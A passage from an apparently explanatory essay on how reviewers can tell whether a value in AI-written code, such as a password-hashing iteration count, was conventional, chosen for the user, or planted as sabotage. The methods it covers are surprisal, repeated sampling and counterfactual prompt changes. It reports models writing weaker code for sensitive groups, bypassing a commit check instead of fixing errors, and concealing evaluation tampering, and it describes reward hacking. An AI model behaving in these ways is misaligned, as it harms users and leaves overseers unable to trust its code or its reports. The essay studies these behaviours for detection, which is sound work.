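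They also state that "naturalness separates authors" once size is controlled for. But the analysis that controls for size concerns defects and does not try to identify authors. It correlates the unpredictability of the code's structure with the number of defects that automatic checkers found, holding code length constant. For human code the correlation was weakly positive (0.05 to 0.06), which agrees in direction with Ray and colleagues. It was also weakly positive for the OpenAI models. In Python it was negative for DeepSeek-Coder (−0.18) and Qwen (−0.14), so their more predictable code tended to have more defects.

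Improta and colleagues attribute the reversal to boilerplate. The most predictable Python from these two models often repeated the same faults, such as unused function arguments. The correlations are small, but they are a reason not to apply a rule about human bugs to AI-written code.

The AI models in the comparison are old, and newer ones may differ. Improta and colleagues also gave 600 of the harder tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The older models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, but Claude's Python functions were almost exactly as long. This result doesn't include a naturalness score for Claude, so we don't know whether its code is as uniform as DeepSeek-Coder's.

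Signs of AI authorship also depend on the setting. Chauhan and Nur's detector scored 0.993 out of 1 on code like its training data, but 0.845 on a test with languages and kinds of software that weren't in that data. Even a perfect detector would only show that a model wrote the function, which a reviewer of AI-written code already knows.

### Values that do not fit their names

A variable's name is often the best clue to what its value should look like. *Nalin* (Patra and Pradel, 2022) uses this to find errors in Python programs. It runs a program, records the values assigned to variables, and uses a neural network to predict whether each name and value belong together. A warning can mean that the value is wrong or that the name is misleading. In a user study, 80% of the warnings matched programmers' judgments, and the tool found 76% of the mismatches the programmers identified.

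Such a tool is useful for finding gross errors, such as a variable called `timeout` that contains a file name. It is much less useful for finding a weak but plausible constant, since 100,000 and 87,000 both fit the name `iterations`. The `pbkdf2_hmac` line passes the number directly to the function, so there is no assignment for the tool to check.

Checking whether a value fits its name can also give a different result from checking its surprisal. If the same misleading name and value appear in twenty of a project's files, the pair is predictable from the project's code, but the name still doesn't fit the value. A new timeout of 47 seconds may be surprising even though it fits its name.

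### Predictable choices and accidental surprises

Low surprisal suggests that a value is a conventional default, but the model may still have considered alternatives and decided to keep the default. The 100,000 has a surprisal of 1 bit whether or not the model first compared it with 600,000.

A surprising value may come straight from the specification. Suppose the user needs digests that match an older system with 87,000 iterations. A model of public code still gives that count about 10 bits, but a neural model that has the request in its context may give it a probability of 0.9. The difference between the two scores is

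log₂ [P(v | code and request) / P(v | code alone)] = log₂ (0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 9.8 bits

A large positive difference suggests that the request accounts for the number. An n-gram model cannot provide this comparison because its context is only a few tokens long and does not reach the request.

A sweep can also produce an unusual number that nobody preferred in advance, such as a learning rate of 0.0137. A slip can do the same, as when someone drops a zero and writes 60,000 instead of 600,000.

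Random sampling also occasionally produces improbable values that nothing in the task calls for. If a program has 200 constants and each has a 1% chance of being a rare draw, two will be rare on average. Lower temperatures make rare draws much less likely. In the invented distribution, the 300 rare iteration counts together appear in 30% of answers at a temperature of 1 but in only about 0.1% at 0.5. An unusual count is harder to explain as chance if the reviewer knows that the model ran at a low temperature.

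### Ordering values for review

Predictability is more useful for deciding what to read first than for working out why a value is there. Ray and colleagues tested the first use by sorting lines from most to least surprising and measuring how quickly a reader who followed that order would find bugs. Over the first 5% of lines, sorting by raw surprise scores did only 17% better than a random order. Over the first 20%, it did nearly twice as well.

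The list improved when Ray and colleagues compared each line with others of its kind. Declarations tend to score high because they introduce new names, while the opening of a loop scores low almost everywhere. They subtracted the average score for each kind of line, divided by the standard deviation, and gave more weight to kinds that had often contained bugs. The new order was more than twice as good as a random one over the first 5% of lines, and comparable to two established bug-finding programs, PMD and FindBugs. Sorting their warnings by surprise also made the warnings more productive to read.

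The same adjustment makes sense for constants. A reviewer can compare iteration counts with iteration counts and timeouts with timeouts, so that port numbers and random seeds don't fill the top of the list. In the invented distribution, 87,000 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for its position, so it is worth checking early. A comment, a specification or a timing script may show within a minute whether the value was deliberate. Nobody has yet shown that the gain Ray and colleagues found for lines of human code also applies to single values in AI-written code.

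Torres, Baltes and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic detection of unusual source code changes*, measure the information in a program's tokens and in its syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. Lowering 600,000 to 100,000 doesn't change the shape of the tree, so a reviewer who wants to catch such an edit needs a measure that includes the number itself.

Sorting values by surprisal puts the most common bad ones last. The 100,000 in the password function has a surprisal of 1 bit, and Flask's debug mode would have scored about as low in code from most of the tools Morkonda and colleagues tested. For parameters with a known safe range, such as iteration counts, key lengths and debug flags, a reviewer should check every value against current advice, however predictable it is.

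## Asking the model again and counting its answers

A reviewer who has the original request and access to the model can resend the request many times and count how often each value appears. If the password function always uses 100,000 iterations, the model strongly favors that number for that request. If the number varies, each value's share of the answers estimates f, which sets the ceiling on the likelihood ratio. These shares describe the model that wrote the line, unlike surprisal under an outside corpus, which describes other people's code.

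### Repeated runs

Coding agents sometimes write passwords straight into configuration files. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. The model returned the same password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, 18 times. It looks random, and a reviewer who saw it in a single file would have no hint that the model produces it often.

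These runs used a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the model returned the same password ten times out of ten, so a reviewer should repeat the request at the temperature of the original session if they can find out what it was. The coding agent that wrote the test scripts for the researchers at Irregular had set the temperature to 0.7, and the researchers didn't notice at first.

Each run also needs a fresh conversation. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for whole sequences of random numbers. Truly random sequences most often contained three repetitions, but those from models trained to follow instructions most often contained none. The numbers in a sequence were also spread much more evenly than numbers requested one at a time. Twenty iteration counts from one conversation could therefore look far more varied than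 the counts in twenty programs written in separate conversations.

Running the same prompt repeatedly can show whether a model's choice is a firm habit or a one-off. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) took 500 coding prompts that had led a model to recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A model can therefore make the same choice every time without a good reason for it, since a package that doesn't exist is no use to the user.

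### Reading the probabilities directly

Counting gives only a rough estimate of how often rare values appear, but some models allow a more exact method. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network, so anyone can run it and read the probability of every possible next token. Users get less of this information from closed models. According to Irregular, they can see at most five alternatives for each token with GPT-5.2 and none with Claude.

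Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used open-weight models to calculate the probability of every answer to a request for a random integer from 1 to N. For each integer n, the calculation is

P(n) = Σ P(v₁ | prompt) × … × P(vₘ | prompt, v₁, …, vₘ₋₁) × P(stop | prompt, v)

where the sum runs over the spellings v of the number, each made of tokens v₁ to vₘ. Ansari included two spellings, with and without a space in front, because a model usually treats them as different tokens. The last factor is the probability that the model stops right after the number, so that answers which go on to become 17 don't count toward 1. If a model starts its answer with the digit 1 in 60% of cases but stops there in only 5% of those, the probability of the answer 1 is 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%.

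The calculation has no sampling error, but it leaves out unusual spellings, such as 17 written as two separate digit tokens. In the one case where Ansari also drew 5,000 samples, the calculation gave the most likely number a probability of 0.579, and the samples gave 0.587.

A reviewer could do the same for an iteration count, but the result would depend on where the calculation starts. If the model has already written a comment that says "about 100 ms", the probability that it writes 100,000 next may be close to 1, even if half of all fresh runs would produce a different comment and count. Written reasoning causes the same difficulty, since a model may settle on the number long before it writes the code. Calculating the probability from the request alone would mean summing over every possible comment and line of reasoning, which is impractical, so the reviewer has to go back to sampling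 whole answers.

### Favourite numbers

Ansari tested 18 lines of open-weight models, at five ranges from 1–5 to 1–100. For 15 of them, it was possible to compare the base model, which has only been through pretraining, with the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. The measure is the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, in which every number is equally likely:

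distance = ½ × Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

Here the probabilities of the valid answers are rescaled to add up to one. A distance of 0 means the model is equally likely to give each valid answer. The maximum, 1 − 1/N (0.967 for N = 30), means it always gives the same number.

All 15 models became less uniform after tuning. The table has five of them, for a number from 1 to 30.

| Model | Distance before tuning | Distance after tuning | Favourite before | Favourite after |
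|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model gives 17 almost every time. No number serves this request better than any other, so the task cannot explain the consistency. The software that draws the tokens doesn't explain it either, since a common setting that discards unlikely tokens typically changed the distance by only 0.035.

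Larger models also give some answers far more often than others. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, 52% of the answers were 37. They also tested OLMo-2 on a set of similar tasks at successive stages of its training. Its average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining for code showed no such rise, which suggests that the later stages caused it.

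Tuning also changed the kinds of numbers the models chose. In Ansari's base models, multiples of ten had about the same total probability as they would in a uniform random choice. In the tuned models they had at most 12%, and almost none when the range was 1–100. The tuned models also hardly ever chose the first or last number in the range. That leaves numbers that look random to people, such as 17 and 42.

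For seeds and other values where almost any number will do, a tuned model may write 17 every time for no reason. Neither the repetition nor the fact that 17 isn't a round number is much evidence that the model chose it for a purpose. When a value has to be unpredictable, as a password does, a strong preference for one value is a security flaw whatever its cause.

The prompts asked for random integers, not code. Code has its own conventions, many of them round numbers, and a model that avoids 10 and 20 as random picks may still set a training script to run for 100,000 iterations. The models Ansari tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and those that can reason before answering ran with that feature off. The exact preferences may well not carry over to code written by current models.

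### One reading of a vague request

A model's programs can be as repetitive as the random numbers it picks, even when the request leaves important choices open. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give the example of a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The request doesn't specify how to compare numbers with text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote code that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author had wanted the largest integer.

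They call this semantic collapse, meaning that repeated samples all follow one reading of a request that allows several. To test for it, they draw one program at a time and run it on a fixed set of inputs. A program counts as the same reading as the first if their outputs match on every input. The test stops at the first program whose outputs differ, which rules out collapse. If none differs within the limit, usually ten programs, the test reports a collapse.

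Richter and Papadakis ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B with three standard sets of Python problems. They were most interested in cases where all ten programs behaved alike and none passed the original tests. For GPT-4.1-mini, this happened on 3% of the tasks in HumanEval, 11% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench, which consists of harder competition problems. Some of the LiveCodeBench failures probably occurred because the problems were hard, not because the model misread them.

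They then tested existing versions of the tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. On MBPP, the share of consistent but wrong answers rose to between 23% and 55%, up to 5.5 times the original rate. It rose less on HumanEval and hardly changed on LiveCodeBench, where the tasks still included examples of the right output. Some of the answers counted as wrong may fit the vague request just as well as the original behaviour, which the tests still required. The important finding for a reviewer is that the model's answers often agreed with each other even when the request was vague. Even with 25 samples, between 24% and 62% of the vaguer MBPP tasks produced only one reading.

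Some coding tools sample several programs and ask the user a question only if the programs disagree. When Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool, it produced a wrong program without asking anything on between 11% and 50% of the vaguer tasks, depending on the task set. A tool like this would never ask about an iteration count that the model always writes the same way.

Comparing outputs also misses many constants. It would separate two password functions with different iteration counts, because their digests differ, but two programs with timeouts of 30 and 60 seconds behave identically unless an input makes them wait more than 30 seconds. For timeouts, retry limits and similar constants, a reviewer has to extract the value from each program and compare the values.

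### How many samples are enough

Ten identical answers can easily hide an alternative. Suppose the model gives some other answer with probability ε. The chance that k independent runs all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the reviewer needs

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

runs, where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε = δ = 0.05, this is log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4, so 59 runs. If all 59 answers agree, the reviewer can be 95% confident that every other answer together has a probability of at most 5%.

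The same formula gives the largest share that other answers could have after a run of identical ones, again with 95% confidence.

| Identical answers | Possible share of all other answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So some of the collapses that Richter and Papadakis found with ten samples were probably incomplete. When they raised the limit to 25 samples, the consistent but wrong share for GPT-4.1-mini on MBPP fell from 11.1% to 8.5%. They estimate that 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is expensive for routine checks, but at about a dollar per function, it is cheap for checking one suspicious line. Repeating a long session of an agent editing a whole project would cost far more.

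The formula assumes the runs are independent. A provider might store an answer and return it again to save computing time, which would make the model look more consistent than it is. Richter and Papadakis guarded against this by spreading their requests over different sessions and access keys.

Counting also works when the value never reappears. If the code under review has 87,000 iterations and none of 59 new runs does, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the model writes 87,000 less than 5% of the time. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio is then at least 20. The reviewer would need 2,995 runs without an 87,000 to show, with the same confidence, that the ceiling is at least 1,000.

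### Habit, preference or purpose

Suppose all 59 runs of the password request give 100,000. A model would do this if it followed convention, if it had a fixed preference of its own, like Gemma's for 17, or if it had a settled purpose, such as keeping logins fast on the user's device or making the passwords easier to crack. Under each explanation, the result has a probability close to 1, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is also close to 1. The 59 runs show that the number was no accident, but they don't help show which explanation is right.

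They also don't show that 100,000 is the only count the model can suggest. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. That was easy because the prompt contained the figures, but GPT-4o was also better at describing how the American public had answered survey questions than at reproducing the spread of answers by simulating one person at a time. A model that always writes 100,000 may also be able to list 600,000 as an alternative if a reviewer asks.

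Scattered answers are more informative. If the 59 runs give 100,000, 150,000, 260,000 and 600,000 in no clear pattern, the exact value probably wasn't chosen for a specific reason. If the code had to match an older system's digests, every run would have used the same count.

Even when the counts vary, the model may have chosen their range for a purpose. If they are all below 200,000, something is keeping them low, and the reviewer should ask about that instead of about any single number. A model that times the function on a busy server may get a different count in each run even though it chooses the count for the same reason every time. A model that weakens passwords only occasionally would produce mostly ordinary counts with a few low ones, so the reviewer should read the unusual runs in full before treating them as noise.

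Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether a stable value would change with the task. GPT-4o answered A every time until Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities so that B had 70%, and then it answered B every time. Its answer had depended on the request all along, but only changing the prompt could reveal that.

### Agreement across models

Sending the same request to models from other developers can help distinguish a shared convention from one model's preference. If five models all write 100,000, they probably learned the number from similar code. If four write 600,000 and the fifth always writes 100,000, the fifth is less likely to be following a convention.

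When asked for a random number, models share some favourites and differ on others. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found that all six models tested preferred 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10. In Ansari's tests, which used two prompt formats for most models, 7 was the favourite in 28 of 33 tuned settings. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, but in only 13 of the 33 settings. Tuning can also push models in opposite directions. It raised the probability of 17 from 3% to almost 100% in Gemma-3-4b and cut it from 18% to 0.04% in Qwen3-1.7B. A stable value that no other model shares is therefore only weak evidence of a hidden aim, because it can be a harmless by-product of training.

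Agreement between models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

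Models also share mistakes in code. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts to each of five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five invented the same 104 package names. Because these packages don't exist, the overlap probably comes from similar training data and similar guesses about how programmers name packages. Such overlap may be the exception, since 81% of the invented names that Spracklen and colleagues collected from older models were each invented by only one model.

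Similar training methods could also make models agree. If several developers reward fast test runs, their models may all start to use low iteration counts, and a reviewer might wrongly attribute the shared value to convention in the training data.

Models can also agree because they are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found seven where at least 36 models gave the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or the question had more than one correct answer. If every model writes 600,000 iterations and the project's own guideline asks for 310,000, the guideline may be out of date, and the reviewer should check when it was written.

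## Changing the task to see whether the value follows

A model that writes 100,000 iterations in every run may still be responding to something in the request. A reviewer can check this with a counterfactual test, by changing one feature of the task, such as the time allowed for a login, and running the model again to see whether the number changes. This tests directly for a deliberate choice, because such a choice depends on its purpose.

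### What an agent intends

The reasoning behind the test comes from formal definitions of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define it for an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good a result is for the agent, and expected utility averages it over the results the agent thinks possible. Roughly, the agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that effect. More exactly, an agent that performs action a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if some set O′ that contains O satisfies

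E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O′ as under a)]

and no smaller part of O′ does. The maximum runs over the alternative actions a′. The right-hand side is the value of the best alternative if the outcomes in O′ would turn out just as they do under a. If that alternative is at least as good, the agent's only reason to prefer a was its effect on O′.

The definition uses a set because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both his cousin Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. He would call off the bombing only if both deaths were guaranteed without it, so he intends to affect both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough to stop him. Sibella's death would then be a side effect, because the set has to be as small as possible.

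Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, tie intention to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Their condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y as under π in circumstances W]

where U is the agent's total utility, π is its policy (its rule for choosing actions), π̂ is an alternative policy, Y is a set of outcomes and W lists the circumstances in which each outcome is held fixed. Again, Y and W have to be as small as possible. The circumstances matter when an agent gets what it was after by luck. An algorithm that picks videos to increase viewing time does not intend the time it gains when a user falls asleep with the app running, because it would have gained that time whatever it showed.

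As an example with invented numbers, suppose that for the password function an honest model assigns a utility of 3 to a fast login and 1 to a strong digest, while a saboteur assigns 3 to a weak digest and 0 to everything else.

| Iteration count | Honest model's utility | Saboteur's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (fast login, weak digest) | 3 | 3 |
| 600,000 (slow login, strong digest) | 1 | 0 |
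| 600,000, if the login were fast anyway | 4 | 0 |
| 600,000, if the digest were weak anyway | 0 | 3 |

The honest model and the saboteur both write 100,000. If a fast login were guaranteed, the honest model would do at least as well with 600,000, so it chose the lower count for the sake of the login, and the weak digest was a side effect. The saboteur chose the lower count to get the weak digest, and the fast login was the side effect. A third model might have no preference between the counts. It would do just as well with 600,000 even if no outcome were guaranteed, so the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition is empty, and the model intended nothing by the number. Under the definition, a conventional default looks like this third case.

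The answer also depends on the alternatives considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends to affect both his income and her opinion. If the alternative is another job at the same pay, which everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, speed may explain why a model wrote 100,000 instead of 600,000, but hardly why it wrote 100,000 instead of 95,000.

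### Intention without a view inside the model

Nobody can read a language model's utilities off its network, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition based on behaviour alone. Write M for the situation, and Γ for the function that gives the agent's policy π in each version of it. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed as under π)

for the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances that makes a difference. In other words, the observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that this agrees with the utility-based definition under two conditions: the agent chooses the best policy in every version of the situation, and it departs from its fallback policy only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to the first condition for the test to be useful, but they admit that how far language models really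 fit it is unclear.

In one trial, a user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

Chacón Sartori (2025) rejects this way of talking. In *Architectures of Error*, he argues that vulnerabilities in AI-written code are unintended consequences of statistical learning, and that any intention behind them belongs to people who tampered with the training. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which describes systems that do complex things without understanding them. But Dennett also defended the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as having goals when doing so predicts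 its behaviour well. A reviewer can take that stance without settling what the model understands. The reviewer only needs to test whether "this model keeps logins fast" predicts the count in a new task better than "this model writes the usual number".

However, the stance makes over-reading easy. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts produced striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to use control conditions, state the mundane explanation in advance and avoid unwarranted mental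 language. A reviewer can make the trainers' mistake by asking a model whether 100,000 is really secure. The wording suggests the answer, so a higher count in the reply is weak evidence about the original choice.

### The test on the iteration count

The first change is to the latency budget for a login, which is 50 milliseconds in one version of the request and one second in another. At the speed given in Beaker's documentation, about one microsecond per iteration, these budgets correspond to 50,000 and 1,000,000 iterations. If a model works from the budget, its two counts should differ about twentyfold. The request should state the server's speed so that the model doesn't have to guess it.

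Second, the reviewer changes the threat, describing the site as a demonstration with made-up accounts in one version and as a shop that criminals have already broken into in the other. Neither version has an exact right answer, but the count should not be lower for the shop.

The third change is to a detail that should not matter, such as the user's name. It also serves as a control, because any rewording can shift a model's output a little, and the reviewer needs to know how much before interpreting the other two changes. Swapping one first name for another is a better control than swapping a bakery for a hospital, because a user's employer or country may affect which security rules apply.

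Each version needs many fresh conversations, because a model's answers vary even when nothing changes. Suppose the share of answers with a low count is p₁ under one version and p₂ under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the reviewer needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each. A drop from 50% to 25% takes 55 runs per version. A rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410.

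Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. Three features with two settings each give eight versions of the request, and running all eight shows, for example, whether the budget matters only when the threat is low.

A change in the count would be hard to interpret if the reviewer tested for sabotage by guaranteeing the harm, as the definition suggests. For example, the reviewer could tell the model that attackers already have every password on the site. A saboteur would then gain nothing from a low count, but an honest model would also gain little from a high one.

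### When the value stays the same

If the model writes 100,000 for both budgets, both threats and every user, the simplest explanation is a conventional default. Ward and colleagues discuss a clear case of habit from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour, even though it had collected the coin in every ordinary game it finished. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them.

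A lack of skill can produce the same result if the model tries to fit the budget but can't work out how long an iteration takes. A reviewer can check this by asking, in a separate conversation, how many iterations fit into 50 milliseconds at one microsecond each. If the model gets the arithmetic right and still writes 100,000 in the program, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. The model may still have overlooked the budget in a long request, so the reviewer should also try placing the budget next to the instruction to write the function.

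A fixed purpose would also leave the value unchanged. A model that always weakened password code would ignore the budget, and so would one that had to match an older system's digests. Large changes to the budget are more informative than small ones, because a model that weighed the alternatives and kept the default of 100,000 for a budget of 100 milliseconds could reasonably keep it for 120.

A strong influence on a model's behavior can hide a weaker one. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email to investors. In 65% of runs, it added a warning that the company's main client was using the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Moving the client to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, a difference small enough to be chance. But after they removed several stronger reasons to warn the investors, the same change lowered the rate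 from 19% to 3%. Similarly, a password file elsewhere in the project that uses 100,000 could hide the budget's effect, so the reviewer would have to remove that file before concluding that the budget has no effect.

### When the value follows a requirement

If a value changes when the budget or the threat changes, that is evidence of a deliberate choice that serves the user. Some of the best evidence that models do this with numbers comes from Zhu and Ler's dataset generators, in which the number of irrelevant columns changed with the target while the random-number interface stayed the same. A single program can therefore contain some constants that follow the task and others that don't, so a result for one constant doesn't carry over to the rest.

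How the value changes matters as well as whether it changes. Published code for banks may contain higher iteration counts than published code for demonstrations. A model that had learned this association would raise the count when the request mentions criminals, without any calculation. Its value would still pass the behavioural test because it depends on the threat. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can count as having intentions under this test. To separate calculation from association, the reviewer can use a requirement that has no stock answer. For example, at 0.8 microseconds per round, a budget of 37 milliseconds allows 46,250 iterations. A model that writes a number close to that has almost certainly used the budget, while one that answers 50,000 may have calculated and rounded or may only have picked a familiar lower number. Varying the budget in several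 steps is better still, since an association is unlikely to produce counts in proportion to every budget.

### When an irrelevant detail matters

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025), details that should not matter appeared to change the security of code. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025, 50 coding tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, and sent every combination five times. Without any description, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

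A follow-up used a prompt to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The resulting programs often looked finished, but all had severe flaws, and 35% hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. The flaws in a similar website for football fans were much milder.

The main comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 programs, against about 48 for a baseline of the same size. If the programs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps are likely among 121 descriptions. The Tibet description also differs from the baseline in two ways, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor industrial control. A control system in an unnamed place would be a better comparison. The finding is still hard to dismiss because the increases appeared for several subjects the Chinese government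 treats as sensitive. Another language model judged the code, and it was right about 91% of the time on 85 answers that a person also scored. That is accurate enough to compare averages but not to judge a single program.

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for certain groups, but CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow the government's line taught it to associate these names with negative things, and that the association spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. The bad code may also be a partial refusal. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning, and the training that led to those refusals might also lower the quality of the answers it does give. One program for a financial institution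 in Tibet contained hard-coded secrets and was not valid PHP. Code that doesn't run wouldn't help a careful saboteur, so this example fits a general loss of quality better than a hidden aim.

Even if the Tibet effect is real, it doesn't explain most of the flaws. The rate of vulnerable programs rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%, so if the description made some programs vulnerable and fixed none, about 70% of the vulnerable programs would have been vulnerable without it. A reviewer who finds one weak constant in a program for a Tibetan customer still has more reason to blame ordinary carelessness.

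In other kinds of work too, models' behaviour commonly changes with details outside the user's request. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments and varied 12 features to see what makes models act against their users' wishes. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model with goals of its own, such as whether its goal conflicts with that of the humans or whether humans are monitoring it. The other six included the date of the scenario and plain instructions not to misbehave. Across 23 models and more than 600,000 runs, the two groups explained about equal parts of the changes in behaviour, according to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*

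The equal split depends on which features the researchers picked, as UK AISI points out, so the results for individual features are more useful. A goal conflict raised the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. An increase is what one would expect from a model that pursues its own goals, but the conflict could also have made the opportunity to misbehave more noticeable, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. When a reviewer suspects sabotage in the password function, the strategic features are the ones to change, such as whether anyone will check the code or whether the site belongs to an organization that the model might have a reason to harm. A count that drops only when nobody is checking is much better evidence of a hidden aim than a count that differs between two first names.

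### Model forensics

Researchers have begun to combine such tests into full investigations of why a model did something alarming. *Model Incrimination* (2026) gave this practice its first name, though the group behind the paper now calls it model forensics. The paper sets up six environments where models working as agents behave in concerning ways. An investigator first reads the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then tests them by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the true reason for the behaviour, investigators judge an explanation by whether independent experiments agree on it.

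In one case involving code, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for type errors (mismatched kinds of data) to a software library and then commit its change. The library already had many such errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

The investigators suspected that the model was avoiding work. If so, it would use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They also tested whether the model had misunderstood the task and thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. When they described the situation and asked what should be done, it never recommended leaving them. They concluded that the model has a real disposition toward less effort.

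It is still unclear whether the model knew that the user would object. The investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see and expected it to choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but it did not. The model may have seen nothing wrong with the shortcut, recognized a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to hide them. A similar result for a weak iteration count would show that the model had not tried to cover it up, but would not explain why it wrote that count.

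The paper also reports that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. A suspicious pattern may therefore need a different explanation in a newer model.

Some explanations become clear only through testing. Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 0528, a later version of R1, a maths evaluation along with a note from a "previous instance" of itself. The note said the earlier instance had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It seems to have been staying consistent with what it took to be its own earlier decision, although an objection to weapons had seemed a likely motive. When the note gave the same reason for tampering but came from a whistleblowing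 developer, R1's rate fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most.

Two further checks support this reading. When the earlier instance had tampered for fun, R1 hid the tampering in only one of 86 runs, so it understood that the note was something to report. R1 also expressed doubt about the note at similar rates whether its earlier self (12.2%) or the developer (16.6%) had written it, so greater trust in its own word doesn't explain the gap. With constants, a model might similarly keep a low count because an earlier session wrote it. Changing the recorded author of the existing code would test for that.

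### Side effects of a changed prompt

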